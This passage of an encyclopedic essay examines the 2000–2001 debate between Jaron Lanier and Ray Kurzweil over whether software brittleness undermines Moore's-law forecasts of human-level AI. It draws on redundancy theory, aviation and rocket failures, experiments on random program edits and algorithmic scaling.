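# The Lanier–Kurzweil debate over software brittleness and Moore's law

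## The exchange between Lanier and Kurzweil, 2000–2001

Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil disagreed about whether steady growth in computing power lets anyone predict when machines will match human intelligence. The debate began in September 2000, when Lanier (2000) argued in *One Half a Manifesto* that it does not, because software fails easily and becomes harder to manage as it grows. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that software was also improving exponentially, though more slowly than hardware, and that engineers could take the methods of intelligence from the human brain. Both texts appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists publish essays and comment on one another's work.

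Lanier, then 40, had coined the term "virtual reality" and co-founded VPL, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles and gloves. In 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a research project that aimed to let people in different places meet over the internet in a shared simulated room. His doubts about software came partly from experience. He told the journalist Damien Cave, in *Artificial Stupidity*, that he had spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software that did not break so easily.

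Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind, and his companies later made music synthesisers and speech recognition software. By his own count, he had been developing software for forty years when he answered Lanier. He specialised in pattern recognition, which covers tasks such as recognising printed letters or spoken words. He was also a well-known forecaster, and Lanier's essay names his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among the works it opposes.

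### Moore's law and the forecasts of the late 1990s

Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Lanier used the term more loosely to mean the regular doubling of computing speed at a given cost. Kurzweil distinguished between the two. In a later talk on Edge, he described Moore's law as the shrinking of transistors on integrated circuits and treated it as one episode in a longer history. He focused on price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys.

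The two men also gave different rates. Lanier said speed for a given cost doubled about every year and a half, while Kurzweil said price-performance doubled about every year. Over thirty years, Lanier's rate gives 20 doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million (2^20), while Kurzweil's gives 30 doublings, or about a billion (2^30). Lanier used the figure of a million when he imagined a cheap consumer machine of about 2030.

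The two men's figures may differ partly because they were counting different things. In his answer to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil explained that a new chip generation arrived about every two years, with twice as many components, each substantially faster than before. If the components also run about twice as fast, computing power quadruples in two years, or doubles every year. Lanier's argument does not depend on whose figure was better. He accepted that hardware was growing exponentially, and he expected many of his readers to live to see the million-fold machine.

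By 2000 several technologists had used this growth to forecast machine intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) claimed that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware. He expected cheap machines to have hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) used computer vision programs that detect edges and motion to estimate that matching the retina would take about 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million million instructions per second. Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020.

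In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed in the same trends but feared them. He said his unease began when he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In a passage quoted in PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*, he expected machines by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time.

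The underlying disagreement predates these texts. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked a handful of theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec, who was working on computer vision, concluded the opposite because his mainframe could not do even that one task in real time. Lanier, unlike McCarthy, was sceptical about AI, but he too thought the field was short of ideas rather than computing power.

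### The texts and their dates

Lanier's essay first appeared on Edge in September 2000, according to a note on Kurzweil's website, which later reprinted the opening as Lanier's *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2000). The Edge page now carries the date 11.10.00, which in Edge's month-first style means 10 November 2000, but people were discussing the essay before then. Kurzweil cites a comment on it by the roboticist Rodney Brooks dated 25 September, and J. R. Molloy (2000) discussed it in a mailing-list post the next day. A version appeared in *Wired* magazine in December. One reader who posted about it on MetaFilter (2000) that month preferred the Edge original because it came with comments by other Edge contributors.

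Lanier was writing his responses to those comments when he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. The event led him to write *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which Edge published on 20 November. In January 2001, Kurzweil set out his general case about exponential trends in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). His direct reply to Lanier, *One Half of an Argument* (2001), followed on 29 July. Kurzweil's website reprinted Lanier's two pieces on 30 July with links to the reply, and Edge carried the reply in its 88th edition, dated 4 August.

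### Lanier's software argument

Lanier criticized a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and attributed to many of his friends and colleagues. He listed six: patterns of information are the best way to understand reality; people are no more than such patterns; subjective experience is unreal or unimportant; something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture; Moore's law will accelerate qualitative as well as quantitative progress in information systems; and computing will merge with biology and physics and transform human life, perhaps by about 2020.

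The fifth belief is the one that matters for software, because anyone who holds it can predict better programs from faster chips. Its wording differs slightly between versions. On the Edge page, Moore's law will accelerate both the qualitative and quantitative aspects of information systems, while in the reprint on Kurzweil's site it will do so "inexorably". This word makes the belief easier to attack, since a person could think the improvement likely without thinking it inexorable. Kurzweil denied that any particular future was inevitable, although he had no doubt that the exponential pace would continue.

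Harvey Blume, writing in The American Prospect, found the essay's objection to all-embracing theories more distinctive than its complaint about software, and regretted that respondents preferred to argue about practical matters. Lanier had invited that argument, however. He suspected that the forecasters had confused ideal, theoretical computers with real ones, and he asked readers to judge that point separately from his views on the first five beliefs.

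He did not set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Hardware improves exponentially. Lanier accepted this without reservation.
2. The craft of writing software does not improve at anything like that rate. He allowed that speech recognition and translation had got better, and that programmers were learning to run larger databases and networks, but he held that the core techniques had not kept up.
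3. Brittleness, the tendency of software to fail outright when something is slightly off, gets worse with size. Large programs accumulate old code, and pieces from different origins do not fit together well.
4. Human-level AI needs software that nobody has shown they can write. Somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and Lanier saw no evidence that humans could.
5. Software that evolves itself will not fill the gap. After more than a decade of research on evolving programs, Lanier saw some impressive isolated results and nothing that made software in general any better.

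Moore's law therefore doesn't give a date for human-level AI. A chart of computing power shows when a machine of a given speed will be affordable, but not when anyone will have the software that human-level AI needs.

Lanier supported the fifth premise with both the research record and an analogy. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on an ordinary operating system would one day grow large enough to rewrite that system. Lanier answered that, in every case he knew of, things that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs adapt quickly to new drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. The analogy is suggestive at best. Lanier said only that the trade-off "might be" inherent, and a pattern among germs and web applets is weak evidence about learning machines that did not yet exist.

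Lanier wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He was therefore claiming that human-level AI depends on new ideas, whose timing cannot be predicted, not that it is impossible or even far away. Cave's article states, in Cave's wording rather than Lanier's, that code cannot keep up with processing power and never will. This omits Lanier's proviso and turns a conditional claim into a flat prediction.

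The proviso makes Lanier's position more reasonable and also harder to test. If AI had stalled for fifty years, his premises would look sound, but if it succeeded early, a defender could always call some new idea unforeseen. The argument can fail clearly only if AI arrives through methods that somebody had identified in advance, or through hardware growth with little new thinking. The route to intelligent software that Kurzweil named in 2001 therefore matters a good deal.

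### Choosing points on exponential curves

Both men accepted the first premise but disagreed about how far anyone could extend the curve behind it. In Atlanta, Kurzweil showed slides of exponential curves. One traced computing power back past the silicon chip to the earliest mechanical calculators. Another ran from early events in the history of life, such as the rapid appearance of many animal groups in the Cambrian explosion, to modern technology. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points" that fitted the curves he wanted to find.

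Lanier used space travel as an example. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the recent failures of Mars missions, then extend the line to show that space exploration would inevitably wind down. Lanier did not believe this projection, but he thought it was no worse than Kurzweil's.

Lanier added two cases in which a real trend did not lead to the extrapolated result. Dinosaurs grew larger, probably in an accelerating arms race, but their growth had a limit. In the 1960s, *Time* magazine extrapolated from rising productivity and predicted that by 2000 no American would need to work for a living. Productivity kept rising exponentially, but people still worked. His possible explanations include population growth, unequal wealth, and the public's rejection of nuclear power. In his view, history contains many exponential processes, each local and bounded,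 that do not converge on a single moment.

Kurzweil replied that adding more points made the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. The question is an effective reply to anyone who denies that computing got cheaper over the century, but Lanier's charge was stronger than that. The comparison does not show that the improvement was exponential, still less that it will remain so.

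Kurzweil's main answer was that growth continues overall because engineers move to a new technology when the old one nears its limit. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very fast, and then leveling off as its potential runs out. He counted five such technologies in computing over the previous century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years. He thought three-dimensional computing would probably be the sixth technology, and pointed to dozens of projects working on it.

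Kurzweil concedes part of Lanier's point here, because he accepts that every individual trend is bounded. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each successor is ready in time and has a sufficiently higher ceiling. Kurzweil expected this in computing because better price-performance is always an advantage, whereas being larger may or may not help an animal. The pressure to find a successor, he argued, therefore never goes away. This is a fair answer to the dinosaur example, but a strong incentive to find a successor does not guarantee that one exists.

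The charge that Kurzweil chose which points to plot is strongest for the history of life, where whoever draws the chart decides which events count as milestones. It is much weaker for computing, where anyone can look up a machine's price and speed and add it to the graph. Lanier's software argument depends only on the computing curve, which he had already accepted. His main complaint in the postscript was that Kurzweil did not distinguish quantity from quality. Computers were getting bigger and faster, he argued, but it did not follow that computer science was improving exponentially.

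Lanier's objection to extrapolation also applied to his own argument. In the essay, he wrote that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the past fifty years of software progress were a guide to the next fifty. He was extrapolating from a trend for which he offered no measurements.

### Which premises Kurzweil denied

Kurzweil disputed the second premise, which few people in 2000 would have questioned. Even Molloy, who thought Lanier had neglected progress in robotics, treated the lag of software behind hardware as already well known. Kurzweil said that programmers' productivity was growing exponentially, though with a longer doubling time than that of hardware. He also denied the third premise, arguing that complex software is not necessarily brittle. Against the fourth, he claimed to have a specific plan for obtaining the software of intelligence by studying the brain region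 by region and reproducing its methods.

Kurzweil was closer to Lanier on the fifth premise than the tone of the exchange suggests. He agreed that nobody would get human-level intelligence by setting up one huge evolutionary program and waiting, because it would get stuck on mediocre solutions. He wanted to use evolutionary methods and neural networks as parts of a larger design, with the brain as the guide. He complained, justifiably, that Lanier had not mentioned this plan. In his essay, Lanier discusses software that people write by hand and software that evolves by itself, but not the possibility of copying methods from the brain.

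Kurzweil also wrote that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he credited to his colleague Lucas Hendrich. It describes people so immersed in the difficulties of their current work that they miss where the whole field is heading. His example was the plan, announced in the mid-1980s, to transcribe the human genome in fifteen years. Sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the job would have taken 10,000 years, but if yearly output doubles every year, the total passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year. He made the same point about the internet, which had tens of thousands of nodes in 1985. Ten annual doublings multiply that by about a thousand, to tens of millions.

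Kurzweil's arithmetic is sound and the mistake he describes is common, but it is less clear that Lanier was making it. Kurzweil picked two cases in which the exponential trend had held, so his examples raise the same question about selection as his charts. Both cases also involve a task with a known size and an obvious unit, bases in one and nodes in the other. The biochemists already knew how to transcribe a stretch of DNA and only had to do it faster. Lanier's fourth premise was that nobody knew how to write the software, and a faster pace does not help with that unless someone can identify a unit for counting progress.

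Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that computing power alone would not produce human-level AI. He called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and gave separate dates for the hardware, about 2020, and the software, about 2030. He could accept Lanier's point because his software date depended not only on Moore's law but also on his plan to reverse-engineer the brain and his belief that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. They still disagreed about whether software must stay brittle as it grows, whether it was improving on a trend of its own, and whether the brain could supply what programmers had not managed to write.

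## What brittleness means, and whether software must have it

In the manifesto, Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends". A glass rod under a load keeps its shape until it snaps, whereas a copper rod bends gradually and visibly. Brittle software likewise works normally until something in it or around it is slightly off, and then it fails outright.

A program is brittle if a small fault can have a large effect. Lanier's essay moves quickly between crashes, slow laptops and irritating word processors, and does not always separate brittleness from other complaints about software. A program can contain thousands of bugs without being brittle if each one only misplaces a line on the screen. Slowness is a separate problem, because a slow program can still give the right answer. Complexity is also different from brittleness. Lanier thought living things were far more complex than any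 program, yet less prone to sudden failure. A brittle program is not always insecure either, since shutting down at the first odd input may keep an intruder out. A program that accepts any password is insecure, but it may run for years without crashing.

A small example shows what Lanier had in mind. This program, in the language Python, adds three prices and prints 20:

```
total = 0
for price in [4, 6, 10]:
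    total = total + price
print(total)
```

Suppose someone types the last line as `print(totel)`. Python does the sum, finds nothing named "totel" and stops with an error message, so the user never sees the result. The same slip in a sentence, "Please bring the totel to the meeting", causes no trouble, because readers work out what the writer meant from the surrounding words.

Other one-character changes to the program have different results. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign makes it print -20, with no warning. Changing the 10 to 11 has only a small effect, making it print 21. Deleting the space after a comma does nothing. Changing one letter can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "The pilot is now ready" becomes "The pilot is not ready". Brittleness is therefore a tendency, and a claim about it needs some idea of how often small changes do serious damage.

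Recent versions of Python print the suggestion "total" with the error message, but the program still stops. The language's designers could have let it continue with the guess, but they preferred a visible failure to a guess that might be wrong. At least some of the brittleness in this example is therefore a choice.

### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people make mistakes. He thought no question mattered more to the future of mankind if the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility. Better tools, or machines that program more carefully than people, could remove a problem caused by human error. But if software is unwieldy by nature, a machine that writes its own successor will have the same problem.

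Lanier attributed some brittleness to human behaviour. Making life easier for future programmers takes time and money, so programmers tend to take shortcuts that make brittleness worse. Faster processors add to the pressure because companies rush out new versions to take advantage of them. Lanier did not think this proved that human error was to blame. He suspected that some of these failings would also appear if something other than a human wrote the code, and a machine with a deadline would have the same reason to take shortcuts.

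Lanier offered what he called metaphorical support from biology for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic. He suggested that if species are programs, nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has changed its own methods, for instance by introducing sex, but it has remained very slow. Lanier's explanation was that a vast and complicated system has an enormous number of possible variations, and finding the few that work takes a long time. He did not think the slowness came from the system's parts, since germs can adapt to antibiotics quickly. Evolution and software also both build up in layers, with slow-changing ones such as operating systems supporting faster-changing ones such as applications. Lanier thought the slow layers usually set the character of the whole.

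Kurzweil replied that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better methods for producing the next. By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. He counted human technology as part of the same process, so he could end the series with the World Wide Web, which took only a few years. Much of the acceleration depends on including technology. Someone who counts only biological evolution can accept Kurzweil's dates and still agree with Lanier that it is slow by engineering standards.

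A bigger problem with the analogy is that it concerns slowness, not sudden failure. Lanier allowed that nature might seem less brittle than software. If living things can be more complex than programs and less brittle, complexity alone cannot be the cause, and the explanation must lie in how people build software. Lanier's later writing moved in this direction. In *The Central Metaphor of Everything*, from December 2001, he argued that Moore's law works for things with simple interfaces to their surroundings and fails for things with complicated ones. He said that this was really the important distinction, rather than the one between hardware and software.

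This claim is narrower than the one in the manifesto, and better. It explains why a program that multiplies large numbers can benefit fully from a faster chip, while an office program that must handle printers, networks and users does not. It doesn't explain why complicated interfaces should cause sudden failure, but Lanier offered an explanation two years later.

### Protocols and patterns

In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* (2003), Lanier traced brittleness to the founders of computer science. Claude Shannon, Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener worked in a world of telegraphs and telephones and modelled information as signals travelling down a wire. Only one point on the wire can be measured at a time, so a signal's meaning depends on when it arrives and on a protocol, a scheme that sender and receiver have agreed in advance.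 Lanier argued that modern programs still work this way inside, as tangles of simulated telegraph wires between their parts.

A protocol works when both sides follow it exactly. Suppose one program sends the date 25/05/2003 to another that expects the month first. There is no month 25, so the receiving program rejects the record, although a person would see what the sender meant.

Lanier's alternative was pattern recognition, in which a component takes many measurements at once and interprets each in light of the others, as an eye does. He described a face-tracking system that he and his colleagues had used to animate a distant person's face in virtual reality. The software lists the local features in a camera image, such as the corner of an eye, with their positions, and compares this list with stored lists known to represent faces. A match need not be exact, so a speck of dirt on the lens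 makes no difference. Lanier also hoped that the software could predict a face's next movement and use its mistakes to tune itself, but he and his colleagues were still testing that idea.

Lanier wanted to build whole systems on this principle and called the approach "phenotropic", meaning the interaction of surfaces. Each module would be small enough for programmers to write reliably by ordinary methods. It would have a user interface that either a person or another module could operate, and modules would recognise one another's states visually, much as a robot navigates a room. Such a system would constantly make small errors and need a great deal of extra computing. Lanier thought these drawbacks worth accepting for a computer that was "almost completely reliable almost all the time".

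Conventional software does tolerate some errors. Lanier's example was TCP, the part of the internet's basic protocols that resends missing data. He called this the easiest case because it assumes the checking code is perfect. In a large program the code always contains faults, and checking the checker can lead to an infinite regress. He thought programmers had put up with protocols for so long because protocols work well in small programs, and everyone learns on small programs.

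With this argument, Lanier gave a fairly definite answer to the question he had asked in 2000. If protocols cause brittleness, then it comes from a style of engineering rather than from software itself, and a different style might avoid it. This brought him closer to Kurzweil, who had written in 2001 that self-organising methods such as neural networks could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Lanier called his proposal speculative and said that testing it by building a very large system would take years.

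The proposal's obvious weakness is that errors can accumulate. If each of 100 modules interprets its neighbour correctly 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole chain works only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). Lanier expected feedback to keep errors from building up, as it does in animals, but he had not yet shown this even for the face tracker. Some jobs also require exact results, such as calculating a bank balance. And the recognisers would run on ordinary code, so the proposal could reduce the damage from mismatches between modules but would not remove faults inside them. Trained models later proved to have sudden failures too.

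### What reliable software costs

Kurzweil objected more directly that some complex software hardly ever fails. He cited programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, whereas human pilots had caused crashes. He gave no figures, but a few good examples are enough to refute a claim about all software.

How much they weaken Lanier's argument depends on what he claimed. Kurzweil quotes him as saying that it is "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex tasks in a reliable but modifiable way, without crashes or security breaches. Since the claim is about software that is both reliable and modifiable, a program that never fails because its owners hardly dare to change it would fit Lanier's description quite well.

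The Space Shuttle's flight software shows that, by the time Lanier wrote, software could be both reliable and modifiable for a customer with a great deal of money and patience. In 1996 the journalist Charles Fishman reported in the magazine *Fast Company* that each of the last three versions, about 420,000 lines long, had contained just one error. About 260 people maintained the software on a budget of some $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line. One upgrade, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, affected about 1.5 per cent of the program, and the specification for that change alone ran to 2,500 pages.

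Another approach is to prove mathematically that software does what its specification says. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls a computer's memory and processor on behalf of other programs. Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which roughly 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly.

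Both cases support Kurzweil's view that brittleness is not inevitable. They give less support for predicting software progress from hardware progress, because most of the money and time went on skilled labor, which Moore's law does not make cheaper.

A proof also cannot show that the specification was sensible. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, and MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. On both flights a false reading set off repeated nose-down commands, and the pilots could not recover. The code carried out Boeing's specification, but the system was brittle because one bad reading was enough to bring down an aircraft whose other parts still worked. The aircraft had a second sensor, and Boeing's revised software compares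 the two, so this particular brittleness came from a design decision that engineers could reverse.

A Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam in February 2009 is closer to Kurzweil's example. The Dutch Safety Board found that a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, led the automatic throttle to cut the engines to idle during the approach, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The crew noticed the loss of speed too late, and nine people died. Kurzweil made his statement eight years earlier, and the pilots could have prevented the accident, but anyone repeating his remark today would have to mention the crash.

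### Whether redundancy helps

George Dyson, a historian of computing, thought von Neumann had already solved the problem that worried Lanier. In a comment that McCarty (2000) quoted in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, a post to a discussion list for humanities scholars, Dyson pointed to von Neumann's 1956 paper on building reliable organisms from unreliable components. Dyson said that reliable code on lousy hardware gives the "same results" as lousy code on reliable hardware. A summary of his 2004 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* gives the history behind the remark. When von Neumann's group built its computer at Princeton in the late 1940s, the programs were small and sound, but the machine kept failing. Later, machines became reliable and most of the trouble came from the growing code.

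The simplest version of the idea is a majority vote. Three components do the same calculation, each with probability *p* of error, and the system takes the answer that at least two of them give. If the errors are independent and the vote-counter works, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent, so the three components together are much more reliable than any one of them.

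The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Valves (vacuum tubes) burn out at different moments, so a fault in one does not predict a fault in another. But three copies of the same faulty program give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a vote among them does not catch the error. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, for example, carried two units to track its position and orientation, one as a backup, and both ran identical software. Both tried to convert a number that was too large for the space allotted to it, and they shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

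Engineers can try to restore independence by asking separate teams to write the same program, but this helps less than one might expect because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. *Software mutational robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2013) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave separate teams an identical task and found that their errors were correlated. Dyson's claim of equal results is therefore false as it stands, because duplicating a program does nothing about mistakes in its design, whereas duplicating a machine protects against random faults.

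Dyson's second suggestion holds up better. He expected lousy code to push computing towards the kind of addressing used in molecular biology, where a molecule finds its partner by matching a template rather than looking up an exact location. Lanier proposed something close to this three years later. Both thought sloppy matching could work, and they differed mainly on whether existing software was already moving towards it.

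### Raymond's objection

Lanier returned to biology in *The Gory Antigora* (2006), this time to contrast it with software. He wrote that a small change to DNA usually has little or no effect on the organism, and evolution can build on such changes, but small changes to software too often cause crashes that "teach observers nothing". Human language, he argued, is also robust because people interpret it, whereas a computer follows code perfectly or not at all. He concluded that software was the only kind of information structure in human experience so far that broke before it bent.

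Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, disputed Lanier's biology in *Reply to Lanier*, on the website Cato Unbound. He argued that no one who has seen what a single mutation can do to the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body will believe that genetic change is smooth. DNA and digital media both use error-correcting codes, which can fail. People rarely notice the failures in biology because most of the victims die in the womb. Raymond also accused Lanier of mistaking the faults of Microsoft Windows for faults of software in general. Users of Linux and MacOS had far less trouble, and he thought this showed that making software robust was a difficult engineering problem, not a mystery.

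Lanier answered that the number of fetuses that die is irrelevant. Some mutations are deadly, but a great many are survivable and differ only slightly in their effects, and these give evolution enough signal among the noise. He claimed that in software "small changes lead to big changes too often" for the same process to work. On operating systems, he said he had lost part of that week to a MacOS update that disrupted his music software. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests that the trouble was not confined to Windows.

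The answer about mutations is the more important of the two. Raymond's fruit fly example doesn't refute it, because a few mutations can be disastrous even if many are harmless. The answer also turns brittleness from a metaphor into a claim about how often changes are disastrous, but neither man had data on this for software.

### Experiments with random edits

Schulte and colleagues tested how often programs still work after random edits. They used 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of code, including web servers, compression and image tools, and four small sorting programs. Each edit copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces. Some edits changed whole statements in the source code, and others changed single instructions in the assembly code, the low-level form that a compiler produces. For each program, the researchers made at least 200 different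 versions for each kind of edit at each level, with one edit per version. They counted an edit as neutral if the program still compiled and passed every test in its test suite.

On average, 36.8 per cent of the edits were neutral, and no program at either level scored below 21.2 per cent. The researchers concluded that their results contradict the common belief that small disturbances ruin software. They also cite estimates from genetics that about 16 per cent of comparable mutations in fruit flies, and about 30 per cent in humans and their relatives, are effectively neutral. Geneticists measure neutrality quite differently, so these figures don't show that programs are more robust than flies, but they do make it hard to argue that software is uniquely brittle.

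A program may pass its tests after an edit because the tests are poor, and the tests for the larger programs ran on average only about 38 per cent of the code. The researchers therefore edited only code that at least one test ran. They also discarded source-code edits that made no difference once compiled. The tests for the sorting programs ran every instruction, and those programs still passed after an average of 26.7 per cent of edits, compared with 43.7 per cent for the larger programs. Weak tests may account for some of that gap, but they cannot account for the whole effect.

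The researchers also examined 35 neutral versions of one sorting program by hand and found that all sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces between the numbers they printed. Ten changed internal values without affecting the result, and six did some unnecessary work. At least 29 of the 35 could not have failed any fair test of sorting.

The twelve with altered spacing could cause problems at the interface between programs, where Lanier's 2003 essay had located the trouble. An extra space is harmless inside the sorting program, and a person reading the output would not care about it, but another program that expected exactly one space might reject the whole list. Tests of one program in isolation will miss failures of this kind, and will usually miss changes in speed, memory use or security as well.

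For one sorting program, the researchers also wrote a deliberately weak test, which checked only that the program compiled and ran without crashing. About 85 per cent of the edited versions passed it, but only about 27 per cent passed the proper tests, so more than half of the edits produced a program that ran without crashing but gave the wrong answer. Whether this counts for or against Lanier's claim that software breaks before it bends depends on how wrong the answers were, and a pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish a list with two numbers out of order from complete nonsense.

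The score also depends on the choice of edits, and Schulte and colleagues admit that a competent programmer could invent edits to produce almost any score. They moved whole statements or instructions that already made sense and never changed single characters, so they did not test the kind of typing error in the Python example. They also changed only the program, not its surroundings, whereas Lanier's brittleness covers both. In 2006 he gave the example of NASA, which could no longer read much of its digital data because the systems that once ran the necessary programs were gone.

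Lanier also said that small changes to software cannot support gradual adaptation, but the experiments are fairly good evidence against this. Starting from a small sorting program, the researchers applied one random edit after another and kept only versions that still passed the tests. After 250 edits, the programs still worked and had become somewhat more tolerant of further edits. The filtering was essential, because if each unfiltered edit had a 36.8 per cent chance of being harmless, a program would survive ten of them only about once in 22,000 attempts.

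They then planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral versions of each program, without using any test that could detect the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one version happened to fix a planted bug, and in total the versions fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Random editing can find useful changes, at least when good tests filter out the bad ones. Repairing a program that already works is a much smaller achievement than writing a new one, so the result does little to answer Lanier's doubt that evolved software would ever start the process leading to human-level AI.

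The same versions help somewhat with redundancy. In a program with 15 planted bugs, the researchers randomly picked ten versions that each fixed one bug. Together, the ten fixed an average of 1.7 different bugs. The average would have been 1 if all ten had always fixed the same bug, and considerably higher if their fixes had been independent, so random editing produced only a little of the variety that voting needs.

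Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, later reported the same robustness in binary executables, the finished files that a computer runs, and large networks of working variants around real programs. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, and his colleagues have proposed that programs are robust because they lose information as they run. If a program checks only whether a number is greater than 10, for example, an error that turns 57 into 58 disappears at that step. The more steps between an error and the output, the more chances the error has to disappear. This makes large programs more tolerant of small internal faults than Lanier supposed, but it also makes the faults harder to find, because a tester who looks only at the output sees nothing wrong until an unusual input lets the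 error through.

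## Why programs were said to get slower and harder to change as they grow

Lanier thought that programs were brittle and that they also became slower and harder to change as they grew, no matter how fast the machine was. He gave four causes. The computation a program needs can grow faster than the amount of data. Some parts of a machine improve more slowly than others and hold the rest back. Large programs fill up with legacy code, which is old code that newer code depends on, and pieces from different origins fit together badly. Finally, programmers in a hurry save time now in ways that make more work for whoever has to change the program later.

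His example for non-technical readers was a laptop program that indexed his files so he could search them by content. Around 1990 the program took about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was far faster and held far more, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

### Computing costs that rise faster than the data

Lanier wrote that doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time a computer needs to solve it. The increase depends on the method. A program that looks for a name in an unsorted list checks each entry, so doubling the list doubles the time. A program that compares every entry with every other takes four times as long when the list doubles. In both cases the work grows as the *k*-th power of the amount of data, where *k* is 1 for the search and 2 for the comparison.

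He added that the overheads of many problems rise more steeply than Moore's law. This comparison is loose, because overheads rise with the amount of data and Moore's law runs over time. To compare them, one must know how fast the data grows. Suppose that data doubles every *D* years and computing speed every *S* years. After *t* years the work has grown by a factor of 2^(*kt*/*D*) and the speed by 2^(*t*/*S*). Run time is work divided by speed, so it changes by a factor of

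2^(*kt*/*D* − *t*/*S*)

Run time therefore rises when *k* is greater than *D*/*S*.

Lanier put *S* at about a year and a half. If data doubles at the same rate, the simple search always takes the same time, and any program whose running time grows more steeply with the data gets slower. If data doubles only every three years, *k* has to exceed 2 before users notice any slowdown. If data doubles every year, even the simple search gets slower, although its method is sound.

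In Lanier's example, computer speed doubles every 18 months, so a computer becomes about 100 times faster in ten years. If "overnight" means eight to ten hours, the indexing work must have grown roughly 800 to 1,000 times. His files must then have grown about thirtyfold if *k* is 2, or as much as the work did if *k* is 1.

Lanier did not give the sizes of his disks, but Apple's laptops offer a rough guide. The Macintosh Portable of 1989 could hold a 40-megabyte disk, and Apple's professional laptops of early 2000 came with 6 to 18 gigabytes, or 150 to 450 times as much. If his files grew in proportion, *k* was between about 1.1 and 1.4. Indexing is largely sorting, and sorting time grows only slightly faster than the number of items. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million comparisons, and sorting two million takes about 42 million, or 2.1 times as many. Most of the slowdown probably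 came from Lanier having many more files, and little from the unfavourable scaling he stressed.

A programmer can also avoid most of the work. Spotlight, Apple's search tool introduced in 2005, updates its index whenever a file changes, so its daily work depends on how many files the user edits rather than how many the disk holds. This improvement came from better design rather than faster chips, which fits Lanier's argument, but it was hardly an unforeseen intellectual achievement.

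His point is much stronger for problems with no fixed *k*. If a program must try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. A machine twice as fast can handle one more choice in the same time, and Lanier's 2030 machine, a million times faster, could handle 20 more. Programmers usually settle for a good answer to such problems instead of the best one.

### Parts of a machine that improve at different rates

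Lanier partly blamed his disk for the slow indexing, because disk capacity had grown faster than read speed. *Latency Lags Bandwidth* (2004), by the computer scientist David Patterson, compares a high-end disk of 1983 with one of 2003. Capacity grew about 2,400-fold, from 30 megabytes to 73.4 gigabytes. The transfer rate grew 143-fold, while the delay before a transfer begins fell only about eightfold. The annual rates of improvement were roughly 48, 28 and 11 per cent.

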